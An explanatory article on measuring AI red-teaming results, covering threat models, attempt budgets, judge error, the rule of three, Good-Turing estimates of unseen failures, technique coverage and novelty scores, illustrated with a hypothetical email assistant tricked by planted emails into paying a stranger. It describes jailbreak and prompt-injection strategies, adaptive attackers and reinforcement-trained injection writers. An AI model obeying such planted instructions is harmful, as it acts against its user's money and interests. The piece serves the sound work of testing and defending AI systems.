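# Novelty and complexity in AI red teaming, and the problem of rare but severe failures

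## What red teaming is and why rare failures escape it

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, so that its makers can measure or repair the failure. The practice goes back to United States military simulations of the 1960s, which *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) says were used to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers now use it for tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. *STAR* (2024) notes that red teaming differs from ordinary use in that the tester wants the bad behaviour to occur.

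Some red-teaming exercises only need to show that a failure exists, and a single example is enough for that. Others try to determine how often a system fails, or whether one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and argue that many published comparisons present numbers as measurements without saying what they measure.

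### The parts of an exercise

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a user's email and can make payments from the user's account. A red team wants to know whether an outsider can get the assistant to send money to the wrong person. The team needs a target, a threat model, a set number of attempts, a way to judge success and a report.

The target is the model or system under attack. Here it could be the language model alone, or the whole product, including its mailbox connection, its payment tool and any screen that asks the user to confirm. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for testing whole systems because AI red teams often concentrate on the model and ignore easier ways to achieve the same goal. In the example, the rest of the product could make an attack harder or easier. A confirmation screen may stop a payment that the model would have made, but a badly secured payment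 service may let a thief in without any email to trick the model.

The threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker can see and change. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker sends one text prompt, sees one reply, and has no access to the model's internals or to the developer's standing instructions. They exclude longer conversations and systems that use tools, so their test does not cover the email assistant. The threat model in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) is closer to that case. The attacker can place text in material that an AI agent will read, knows what the user has asked the agent to do, and learns after every attempt whether it worked. Damianakis and Psounis call this deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows so much and risks detection with every failed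 attempt.

An adversarial input is one that somebody chose or built to cause a failure. The two most important types are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for a forged invoice as part of a story. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, so that the model acts against its user. For example, a stranger's email could contain instructions that lead the assistant to pay the stranger, even if the user never opens it.

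Testers often reuse templates, which are known attack texts with a slot for the harmful goal. A technique is a broader concept, meaning a distinct way of constructing an attack. Posing as the user's bank is one technique, however the attacker words the letter, and switching to another language halfway through is another. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of 34 techniques in six classes.

The budget is the number of attempts the attacker gets, and it can change the result completely. If each try at a goal has an independent chance $p$ of working, then at least one of $K$ tries works with probability

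$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$ this comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods had allowed one method 392 tries at each goal but scored only a single reply from the other. The reported success rates, 89% and 31%, therefore don't show which method was better. The number of attempts matters as much for injections. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that, in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate against a version that operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. (If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some cases must be much harder to break than others.) In a constrained coding environment, the rate was zero after 200 attempts.

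The judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. For the email assistant, it can be a small program that checks whether money left the account, but judging harmful text is much harder. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies from two models under one attack method, and obtained success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. One judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Another missed most of the successful requests for misinformation against one model. These two judges differed on which model was weaker, while human labels showed little difference between the models.

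Judge errors weigh most heavily on rare failures. Write $\alpha$ for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR for the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the true success rate is one in a thousand, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but also flags 1% of harmless replies, the reported rate will be about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. More than nine in ten of the flagged replies will be harmless, so a team looking for rare failures will spend most of its time reading false alarms.

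The report describes what broke and how. Its main measure is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test scenarios in which the attack works. A team that sends 100 emails in each of ten scenarios and gets one payment in every scenario has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. Coverage is the share of a stated list of techniques, harms or entry points that the team tested or, where a source specifies this, found to work. Depth is the effort spent refining or repeating attacks within one technique or scenario. Sending a thousand rewordings of the bank letter adds depth but covers only one technique, while a thousand emails could have been spread across all 34 techniques.

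### From hand-written attacks to models that attack models

The two founding studies of language-model red teaming date from 2022, and both ran into problems that remain. For Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers, who wrote 38,961 attacks. Each worker held an open-ended conversation with an assistant, picked the more harmful of two candidate replies at every turn, and then scored the attack from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers rescored a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement. Reducing the scores to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

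The attacks also lacked variety. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of them, and some of these workers, who were paid by the task, reused a template for soliciting insults, filling in different words each time. Whole categories of attack were missing. The models' training data included Python code, yet the researchers saw no attacks on their ability to write programs. Anthropic's own staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked, but the collection contained no attacks of that type.

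*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had described an automated method some months earlier. One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 failures, or 3.7%. The team then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and shifts it towards whatever earned the reward. The success rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". This tendency to repeat one kind of successful question is called diversity collapse, and it occurred even though the training included a penalty meant to prevent it.

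Automated search developed quickly from there. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a 2023 method that used a model's internal gradients to find attack strings, followed by attackers that refine each attempt based on the target's reply. Attackers that do this, whether human or machine, are called adaptive attackers. The usual setup still has the three parts that Perez and colleagues used. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists them as an attack model, a target model and a judge model.

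### Why known attacks lose their value

Red teams can collect every successful attack and run the collection against each new model as a convenient test. But developers can also train a model against these attacks, and the model may then learn to recognise their surface features without becoming any safer against new attacks with the same goal.

Maple and colleagues have suggestive evidence of this. They ran known jailbreak techniques against eight models and compared the replies with those to the same harmful requests stated plainly. On average, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but in three of the larger models the unsafe share fell under attack. One explanation they offer is that these models refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. Others include real robustness, judge error and a failure to understand the altered request, and the data are not enough to determine which is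 right. The researchers keep their attack set secret, partly so that nobody can train on it.

Comparisons between fixed and adaptive attacks give firmer evidence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on a small open model, taking the most successful attack against each. Fixed templates succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and adaptive attacks 41.8%. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one family of static templates almost never worked against either model, while an adaptive tree search, which branches out from its more promising attempts, succeeded in 5% to 9% of cases. But a single persuasive message without feedback succeeded 7.63% of the time against a later model, Fable 5.1, so feedback is not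 always necessary.

A test can find no failures because its attacks are weak, even when the system is vulnerable. Damianakis and Psounis took an attack template written for one benchmark, AgentDojo, and ran it unchanged on the 41 scenarios of another. It broke none. They then let an attacker model rework the template using feedback, with up to 529 attempts per scenario, and it broke 12. They also quote Anthropic's warning, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security."

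Computer security had this problem earlier. According to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years. An old dataset can still show that a repaired fault has come back, but it is much less useful for finding faults that nobody has collected yet, many of which are rare.

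### Three senses of "rare"

People call a failure rare for three different reasons, and the email assistant can suffer from all of them.

A failure may be rare because the input that triggers it seldom occurs in ordinary use. Suppose an AI assistant pays an old invoice a second time whenever a forwarded thread quotes it in a certain layout, and one email in ten million has that layout. A test on 10,000 real emails will almost certainly miss the fault, but in a service that handles 50 million emails a day, it will occur about five times daily.

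A failure can also be rare because the harmful output seldom follows from a given input. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the assistant might read the same plain invoice correctly almost every time and write down the wrong account number once in ten million readings. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the model's continuation has some unusual property. They point out that safety training tends to produce such failures. Before safety training, a model often gives undesirable replies, and the training makes them improbable without necessarily removing them.

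Both of these have a definite probability once somebody fixes the model and says what ordinary use looks like. Let $q(x)$ be the share of ordinary emails that are exactly $x$, and $p(x)$ the chance that the assistant makes a wrong payment after reading $x$. The failure rate per email is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,p(x).$$

The double-paid invoice has a high $p(x)$ and a tiny $q(x)$, while the miscopied account number has a tiny $p(x)$ and a high $q(x)$. Numbers this small exist but are difficult to measure, mostly because doing so takes a large sample.

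In the remaining sense, the dangerous input is a tiny part of all possible inputs, but an attacker can search for it. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacking a language model as a search through a vast space of language for prompts that provoke abnormal behaviour. Suppose one possible email in a trillion would make the assistant pay a stranger, and no honest correspondent would ever write it. The failure rate under $q$ is zero. Then a thief opens an account with the same service, sends himself emails, watches what the assistant does, and after 200 tries finds a text that works. He sends it to 10,000 customers. The failure rate jumps, although neither the model nor the share of dangerous texts among all possible emails has changed. The rate drops again when the company blocks the text, until the thief rewrites it.

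So this failure has no fixed probability. The formula needs the attacker's distribution of emails in place of $q$, and that distribution depends on the attacker's skill, budget, knowledge of the product and expected profit, and on the defence itself. A red team can state only a conditional rate, which is how often a particular attacker succeeded with a given amount of knowledge and number of attempts. This is why Chouldechova and colleagues insist that a success rate needs a threat model, which they define as specifying what counts as success, which goals the attacker draws from and under what conditions the attacker works. One can still forecast how many thieves will try and how hard, but that is a forecast of human behaviour, and it will change once the assistant controls enough money to make an attack worthwhile.

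Randomness in the output also doesn't protect against somebody who can repeat the input. A thief whose email works one time in a hundred can send it a few hundred times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the wording very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge.

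If a company routinely tests ten times as many ordinary emails, it has roughly ten times the chance of finding either the double-paid invoice or the miscopied account number. The extra testing does almost nothing to reveal the thief's text, because that text does not appear in ordinary mail until somebody has searched for it.

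## What a clean test result can and cannot prove

A red team draws 10,000 emails at random from ordinary traffic, gives them to the email assistant, and sees no wrong payments. The assistant may never make one, or it may make them so rarely that none occurred in this sample. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result.

### The rule of three

If every email has the same independent chance $p$ of causing a failure, then $n$ emails cause none with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians stop at the value of $p$ for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

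$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 .$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They give it for $n$ above 30 because it is less accurate in small samples. With ten clean tests, the rule gives 30%, but the exact answer is 26%.

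For 10,000 clean emails the upper limit is 0.03%. At 10 million uses a day, that is 3,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the team would need 30 million clean tests, or three full days of traffic. (Importance sampling, which draws failure-prone inputs more often and corrects for this afterwards, can sometimes get by with far fewer.)

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.03%, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is below 0.03% with 95% probability, or that 0.03% is a good guess at the rate. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires a prior, which states how plausible the various rates were before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when there are no failures to count.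 Of two standard ones, the uniform prior leads to about 1,000 expected failures a day in the example, and the Jeffreys prior leads to about 500. The paper recommends a prior based on real information, which for the assistant could be the record of an earlier version.

It also warns that a cautious upper limit can distort later calculations. If the team checks the same 10,000 emails for 100 kinds of failure and finds none, each kind has an upper limit of 0.03%, and adding these limits gives a total risk of up to 3%. But no email showed a failure of any kind, so the limit for all 100 together is also 0.03%. Drug safety has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to side effects that doctors first report after a drug goes on sale, which can make a side effect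 look more common than it is.

The calculation also assumes that the team would have noticed a failure. When a study reports that a treatment had no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In red teaming, detecting failures depends on the judge. If the judge catches a share TPR of real failures, each test raises an alarm with probability $\text{TPR}\cdot p$, and the upper limit becomes $3/(n\cdot\text{TPR})$. A judge that misses half of the wrong payments doubles the limit to 6,000 a day. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) notes that statistical guarantees for software cover only the kinds of fault the checking program can recognise. For any other kind, TPR is zero, and no number of clean tests gives a limit.

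Tests can depend on each other in less obvious ways. The 10,000 emails might consist of 100 originals with 100 rewordings of each. If failures depend on the original and not on the wording, the team effectively has 100 tests and the limit is 3%. Tests can also affect each other if the assistant has a memory, because one email can change how it handles the next. For software of this type, Böhme suggests starting every test from the same saved state. If a team finds a failure, repairs it and then gets a clean result on the same 10,000 emails, the rule of three no longer applies, because the developers have adjusted the system to those emails.

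### What repetition does to a small probability

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, an attack with a 0.1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts with probability 63%. (It isn't 100%, although the expected number of successes is one, because some runs have several successes and others have none.)

If $p$ is at the rule of three's upper limit of $3/n$, this formula gives a 95% chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts. So after 10,000 clean tests, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts of the same kind could still have a 95% chance of succeeding. The chance is up to 26% with 1,000 attempts and up to 3% with 100. A clean result therefore puts a low upper limit on the chance of success only for attackers who make far fewer attempts than the red team did, and only if they attack in the same way.

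The formula holds only if $p$ is the same on every attempt, and an average can hide large differences between scenarios. An average attack success rate of 0.1% could mean that every scenario has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, or that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a thousand and never in the others. An attacker who picks a scenario at random and tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the uniform case but only a 0.1% chance in the uneven one. If the attacker can switch to a new scenario after each failed attempt, the chance is about 63% in both cases. A report should therefore give results by scenario along with the overall rate.

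### Estimating what the tests have not yet shown

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. But tests also reveal different kinds of behaviour, and the number of kinds that appeared only once is a clue to how much the team has not seen.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) developed this idea for fuzzing, automated software testing with very large numbers of generated inputs. He compares the tester to an ecologist who samples insects and spiders in a rainforest. Each input is like one animal, and the program's behaviour on that input is like the animal's species. The ecologist can't catch every animal, but can estimate from the sample how many of them belong to species nobody has caught yet. Without such a method, testers had little guidance. In his other 2018 paper, Böhme recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how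 much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, and researchers decided when to stop mostly from experience.

The estimate he uses is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, to whom Good credited it. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in $n$ tests, the estimated probability that the next test will show a new kind is

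$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, pick one of the $n$ tests at random and pretend that it came last. It would have shown something new only if no other test showed the same kind, which is true of exactly $f_1$ tests. More formally, let $p_i$ be the probability that a test shows kind $i$. Then the expected value of $f_1/n$ is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

and this is also the expected probability of meeting a new kind after $n-1$ tests. The estimate therefore lags behind by a single test, and is on average very slightly too high.

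Suppose the team runs 2,000 tests on the email assistant. Most show normal behaviour, some kinds of failure appear several times, and 12 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure is $12/2{,}000$, or 0.6%, so the team can expect a new kind about once in 167 tests at first. The estimate doesn't show how bad the new failures will be or how many kinds remain. The 0.6% could come from 60 kinds with a probability of one in 10,000 each, or from 6,000 kinds with a probability of one in a million each.

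Böhme demonstrates the method on libjpeg-turbo, a library that browsers use to read images. He ran a fuzzer called AFL on it and defined a kind as a path through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 such paths were left, and the estimate fell to about eight in ten million. The program never crashed. Since a first crash would count as a new kind, the chance that the next input crashes the program is no higher than the chance of a new kind.

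The total number of kinds is much harder to estimate. Böhme adds roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number already found, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of kinds that appear exactly once and exactly twice. His figures imply totals of about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the later estimate was too low, and the earlier one was probably too high.

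The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992, in a passage that Böhme quotes, that testers cannot legitimately extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly in between, while software can react completely differently to two almost identical inputs. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require smoothness, because it only estimates how often new behaviour will turn up if the tester keeps drawing inputs from the same source, not what any particular untested input will do. Böhme admits that one can easily write a program with a branch that almost never runs, but says typical programs are not like this. His answer is fine for accidental failures but much less reassuring for a system under attack, because an attacker may spend weeks looking for such a branch.

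### How the estimate can go wrong

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people who try out software before its release. The result, which the paper calls a conservative upper bound, is one only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the runs. Unlike the rule of three, $f_1/n$ has no built-in safety margin. If all 2,000 tests of the email assistant had shown the same normal behaviour, $f_1/n$ would be zero, while the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.15%.

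Their argument about where the tests come from is more convincing. When a fuzzer generates the inputs, $f_1/n$ estimates what the fuzzer will find next, and when users supply them, it estimates what the next user will run into. The two estimates can be very different. Ten defects in an obscure menu may matter less to users than one on the sign-in screen, even if a fuzzer reaches the menu more easily. Similarly, if the team's 2,000 emails are all versions of the bank letter, the 0.6% applies only to further versions of that letter.

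Repairs also change what the estimate covers. Suppose the assistant crashes on 30% of emails because it can't open a common type of attachment. Any injection inside those attachments stays hidden until a developer fixes the crash. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas correctly note that a hidden defect can't affect more users than the defect that hides it, and they argue that hidden defects therefore need no separate treatment. But the crash has appeared hundreds of times, so it adds nothing to $f_1$, and the estimate can be close to zero right before a repair that exposes 30% of all emails to a new problem. They limit their claim to the software in its current state. A red team should limit its own claims in the same way and test again after each repair.

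The team also has to decide what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the Good-Turing approach to machine-learning systems in use, treats defining these kinds as a key step. If the team counts every new wording as a new kind, all 2,000 tests are unique and the estimate is 100%. If it puts every failure under "wrong payment", the estimate is probably zero. The 0.6% is meaningful only for a particular list of kinds, and a team that chooses the list after seeing the results can get almost any estimate it wants.

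The formula also assumes that each test shows only one kind. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a rarely used section and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and $f_1/n$ becomes 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the tests that reach at least one such piece. Three tests do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their estimator's median error was one-fifth that of the usual estimator. A red team has the same problem when one conversation contains an insult, a leaked address and a wrong payment, and it can likewise count conversations instead of labels.

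### What an adaptive attacker changes

Both methods assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the tests, but an attacker who learns from failures changes that source with every attempt.

Even AFL does this in a simple way. It keeps inputs that reached new code and alters them to make its next inputs, so it becomes better at reaching certain parts of the program. Böhme (2018) found that the estimates performed well in spite of this, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) came to a much less favourable conclusion. In this type of fuzzing, the chance of finding a given error rises over time, and the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down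 to that level. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the rising chance of finding an error.

This error makes the estimate too low, whereas Lee and Böhme found that linked kinds make it too high. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A human attacker, or a language model that writes attacks, fits the assumptions less well than AFL does. AFL can produce only the inputs allowed by its starting files and its rules for altering them, and Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only within that space. A thief can abandon the bank letter and invent a technique that the red team never used. Like any attack success rate, the estimate therefore applies to the attacker who made the attempts and is at best a rough indication for others.

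### Techniques that nobody tested

Leaving a technique out of a test can only make the target look safer. Damianakis and Psounis express this with a short inequality. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all classes of technique, and let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best attacker who uses only class $c$. A target is only as robust as its weakest point, so its robustness is the smallest $R_c$. If the red team tests only the classes in a smaller set $S$, then

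$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in \mathcal{C}} R_c .$$

Every class in $S$ is also in $\mathcal{C}$, so the minimum over $\mathcal{C}$ can't be larger than the minimum over $S$. The two are equal only if $S$ includes a class with the lowest survival rate in $\mathcal{C}$. Suppose the email assistant survives 97%, 95% and 90% of scenarios against three tested classes, and 40% against a fourth that nobody tried. The measured minimum is 90%, but the true minimum is at most 40%. Adding a class to the test can only lower the measured minimum or leave it unchanged.

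This doesn't hold for an average success rate, which is what most benchmarks report. Adding a technique that never works lowers the average and makes the target look safer, even though an attacker can still do everything they could before. The average also doesn't reflect weaknesses, or repairs, in techniques that the benchmark leaves out.

Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the size of the gap with figures from Google DeepMind. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but only 36% against an attacker restricted to one technique, in which the planted text imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker should be able to use that technique too, but apparently it didn't use it enough, or not well enough. This points to a second reason why measured robustness is too high. $R_c$ is defined for the best possible attacker within a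 class, but a real test uses an attacker with limited skill and a limited number of attempts, so a test can include a technique without showing how well it can work.

A target that survives every attack class separately could still fail against two of them together. Damianakis and Psounis report that the median hand-collected injection template draws on three techniques from two classes, yet they write each attack in their own sweep around a single sub-technique. An attacker who is free to combine classes can do everything one restricted to a single class can, and possibly more.

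### Spreading attempts or concentrating them

A team with a limited budget has to decide how many techniques to try and how many times to try each. Suppose the team can make 1,000 attempts in total and has 100 techniques, exactly one of which works against the target. The team doesn't know which one, and each attempt with it has an independent 1% chance of success.

If the team makes ten attempts with every technique, it is certain to include the right one, and it succeeds with probability

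$$1-0.99^{10} = 9.6\%.$$

If it instead picks ten techniques at random and makes 100 attempts with each, it has a 10% chance of including the right one. Its overall chance is

$$0.1\times(1-0.99^{100}) = 6.3\%.$$

Spreading attempts across techniques works better because repeating one technique has diminishing returns. The hundredth attempt is useful only if the previous 99 failed, which happens only 37% of the time with the right technique. Using that attempt on an untried technique makes it almost three times as likely to produce the first success.

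The size of the advantage depends on how easily the working technique works:

| Chance per attempt with the working technique | 10 attempts on each of 100 techniques | 100 attempts on each of 10 techniques | 1,000 attempts on 1 technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.100% | 0.0995% | 0.095% |

Trying many different techniques is nearly all that matters when a technique works half the time. But when it works only once in 10,000 attempts, how testers divide their attempts among techniques makes hardly any difference, because no technique gets enough attempts for the returns to diminish much.

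All of this assumes that a failed attempt teaches the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that the attacker improves with practice, so that the first attempt with the right technique has a 0.1% chance of working, the tenth a 1% chance and the hundredth a 10% chance. Ten attempts on each technique now succeed with probability 5.4%, and 100 attempts on each of ten techniques succeed with probability 9.9%. Concentrating does better here because later attempts are much more likely to work and the broad search never reaches them. Spreading is better when the chance of success stays the same or falls from one attempt to the next, while concentrating can be better when it rises. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found a rising chance of this kind in fuzzing.

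Damianakis and Psounis suggest why the chance might rise in attacks on language models. They conjecture that successful injections lie close together in regions, one for each technique, and that small edits rarely cross the gaps between regions. A failed attempt may then be a near miss that another variant of the same technique can fix. They call this an intuition behind their design, not an established fact, although in their own runs refining a strong starting attack broke more scenarios than a sweep through all the techniques.

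Near misses also help a team decide which techniques to try repeatedly. In the earlier case with a constant 1% chance, the team could spend its first 100 attempts trying every technique once. If the replies allow it to narrow the search to ten techniques that include the right one, it can give each of them 90 more attempts, and its chance of success rises from 9.6% to 60%. If it drops the right technique because the replies were misleading, its chance is only 1%. The benefit of a mixed strategy depends heavily on whether a near miss indicates that a technique is promising.

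Without such feedback, even the best allocation in the table leaves a lot of doubt. If the working technique has a 1% chance per attempt, ten attempts on each of the 100 techniques will find nothing about 90% of the time. When all 1,000 attempts fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate, but this limit applies to attempts spread evenly over the techniques. A thief who knows the right one succeeds on 1% of attempts. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the team would need about 300 attempts on every technique, or 30,000 in all.

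## Measuring novelty and complexity, and what recorded attacks look like

To spread its attempts over many techniques, a red team has to tell new techniques from reworded old ones. If 2,000 emails each got the email assistant to pay a stranger, the team may have found 2,000 weaknesses or only one. Reading all the emails takes days, and an automated attacker can write 2,000 more overnight, so researchers score novelty and complexity automatically.

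### New compared with what?

An attack is new only relative to some collection of earlier attacks. Suppose a tester targets an AI assistant with an email that poses as a bank's fraud department and demands an urgent transfer. The attack is new to the exercise if none of the tester's colleagues have tried it, and new to the target if the company has never tested or trained the assistant on anything like it. It isn't new to the field, because people have long impersonated banks.

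Checking for novelty within the exercise keeps a team from paying for the same finding twice. Novelty to the target helps show whether the assistant's defences extend beyond the attacks its developers already had. Novelty to the field is the hardest to establish because nobody has a complete collection of known attacks. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, which they believe is the largest of its kind. But they note that the logs of Gandalf, a game in which players attack a chatbot, hold over 40 million submissions and remain private.

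### Word overlap, embeddings and cells

One popular score, Self-BLEU, measures how many strings of words a new attack shares with earlier ones. It adapts BLEU, a score that researchers devised for grading machine translation. For each string length $n$, let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word strings in the new text that also occur in the reference texts. With strings of one and two words, and leaving out BLEU's penalty for short texts, the score is

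$$\sqrt{p_1\,p_2}.$$

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that Self-BLEU uses the attacker's own previous attacks as the reference texts. A lower score means less overlap with them and, supposedly, more diversity.

Suppose an earlier email contained the request "please send the payment today", and a new one says "please send the money today". Four of the five words match, and so do two of the four pairs of adjacent words, so the score is $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.5} = 0.63$. The request "kindly transfer our fee now" shares no words with the first and scores zero, which makes it as new as possible by this measure, although it is the same bare request.

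Sentence embeddings are meant to solve this problem. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and its training gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Researchers usually compare two lists $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A simplified model might represent each email with only two numbers, one for payments and one for gardening. Both payment requests come out as $(1,0)$, so their similarity is 1 and the synonyms make no difference. If the attacker adds an equally long passage about roses, the new email becomes $(1,1)$ and its similarity to the original drops to 0.71, so it is measured as more novel even though the attack hasn't changed.

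Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and wording affects them too. Damianakis and Psounis took 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, sorted them into 33 clusters by their embeddings, and measured how well the clusters matched labels for the techniques in each template, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. An ordinary embedding model scored 0.34 on average, while sorting the templates by benchmark scored 0.40. (Without the largest benchmark, the two were about equal.) When the researchers instructed the model to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic, the score rose to 0.51. Even then, two templates from different benchmarks with exactly the same techniques ended up in the same cluster only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs, because each benchmark's writing style made the same technique look different.

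Wang and colleagues object that neither score captures meaningful differences in attack strategy. They propose a grid with 14 categories of harm along one side and attack styles, such as role play and slang, along the other. They count an attack as new if it falls into an empty cell.

For the email assistant, a small six-cell grid might cross two harms (wrong payments and leaked contacts) with three techniques (a false identity, a fake system notice and encoded text). The first successful letter posing as the bank fills the cell for wrong payments through a false identity. Another letter of the same kind fills no new cell, however the attacker words it. A letter posing as the bank to get the user's contacts fills a second cell, although only the goal is new. A team interested in techniques should therefore count harms and techniques separately.

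A grid's weakness is that somebody has to define its cells in advance. An attack that uses an unlisted technique has no cell of its own, so the most original attack in the collection may end up in an ill-fitting cell or in none. A judge also has to assign the labels, and a judge's mistakes can create false novelty or hide real novelty. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports separate scores for the diversity of attacks and of attack styles, and also prints sample attacks because diversity is so hard to measure.

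### Attackers that learn to beat the score

These weaknesses matter much more once an automated attacker has a reason to exploit them. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained a language model to write prompt injections and rewarded it whenever one worked. It tended to settle on a single pattern and use it for every goal. The researchers then trained further attackers with an extra reward for scoring well on some measure of diversity. All the scores below measure similarity, so lower numbers mean more variety:

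| Extra reward | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a model judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Low similarity according to the judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Low word overlap and embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |
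| (The bare goals, with no attacker) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |

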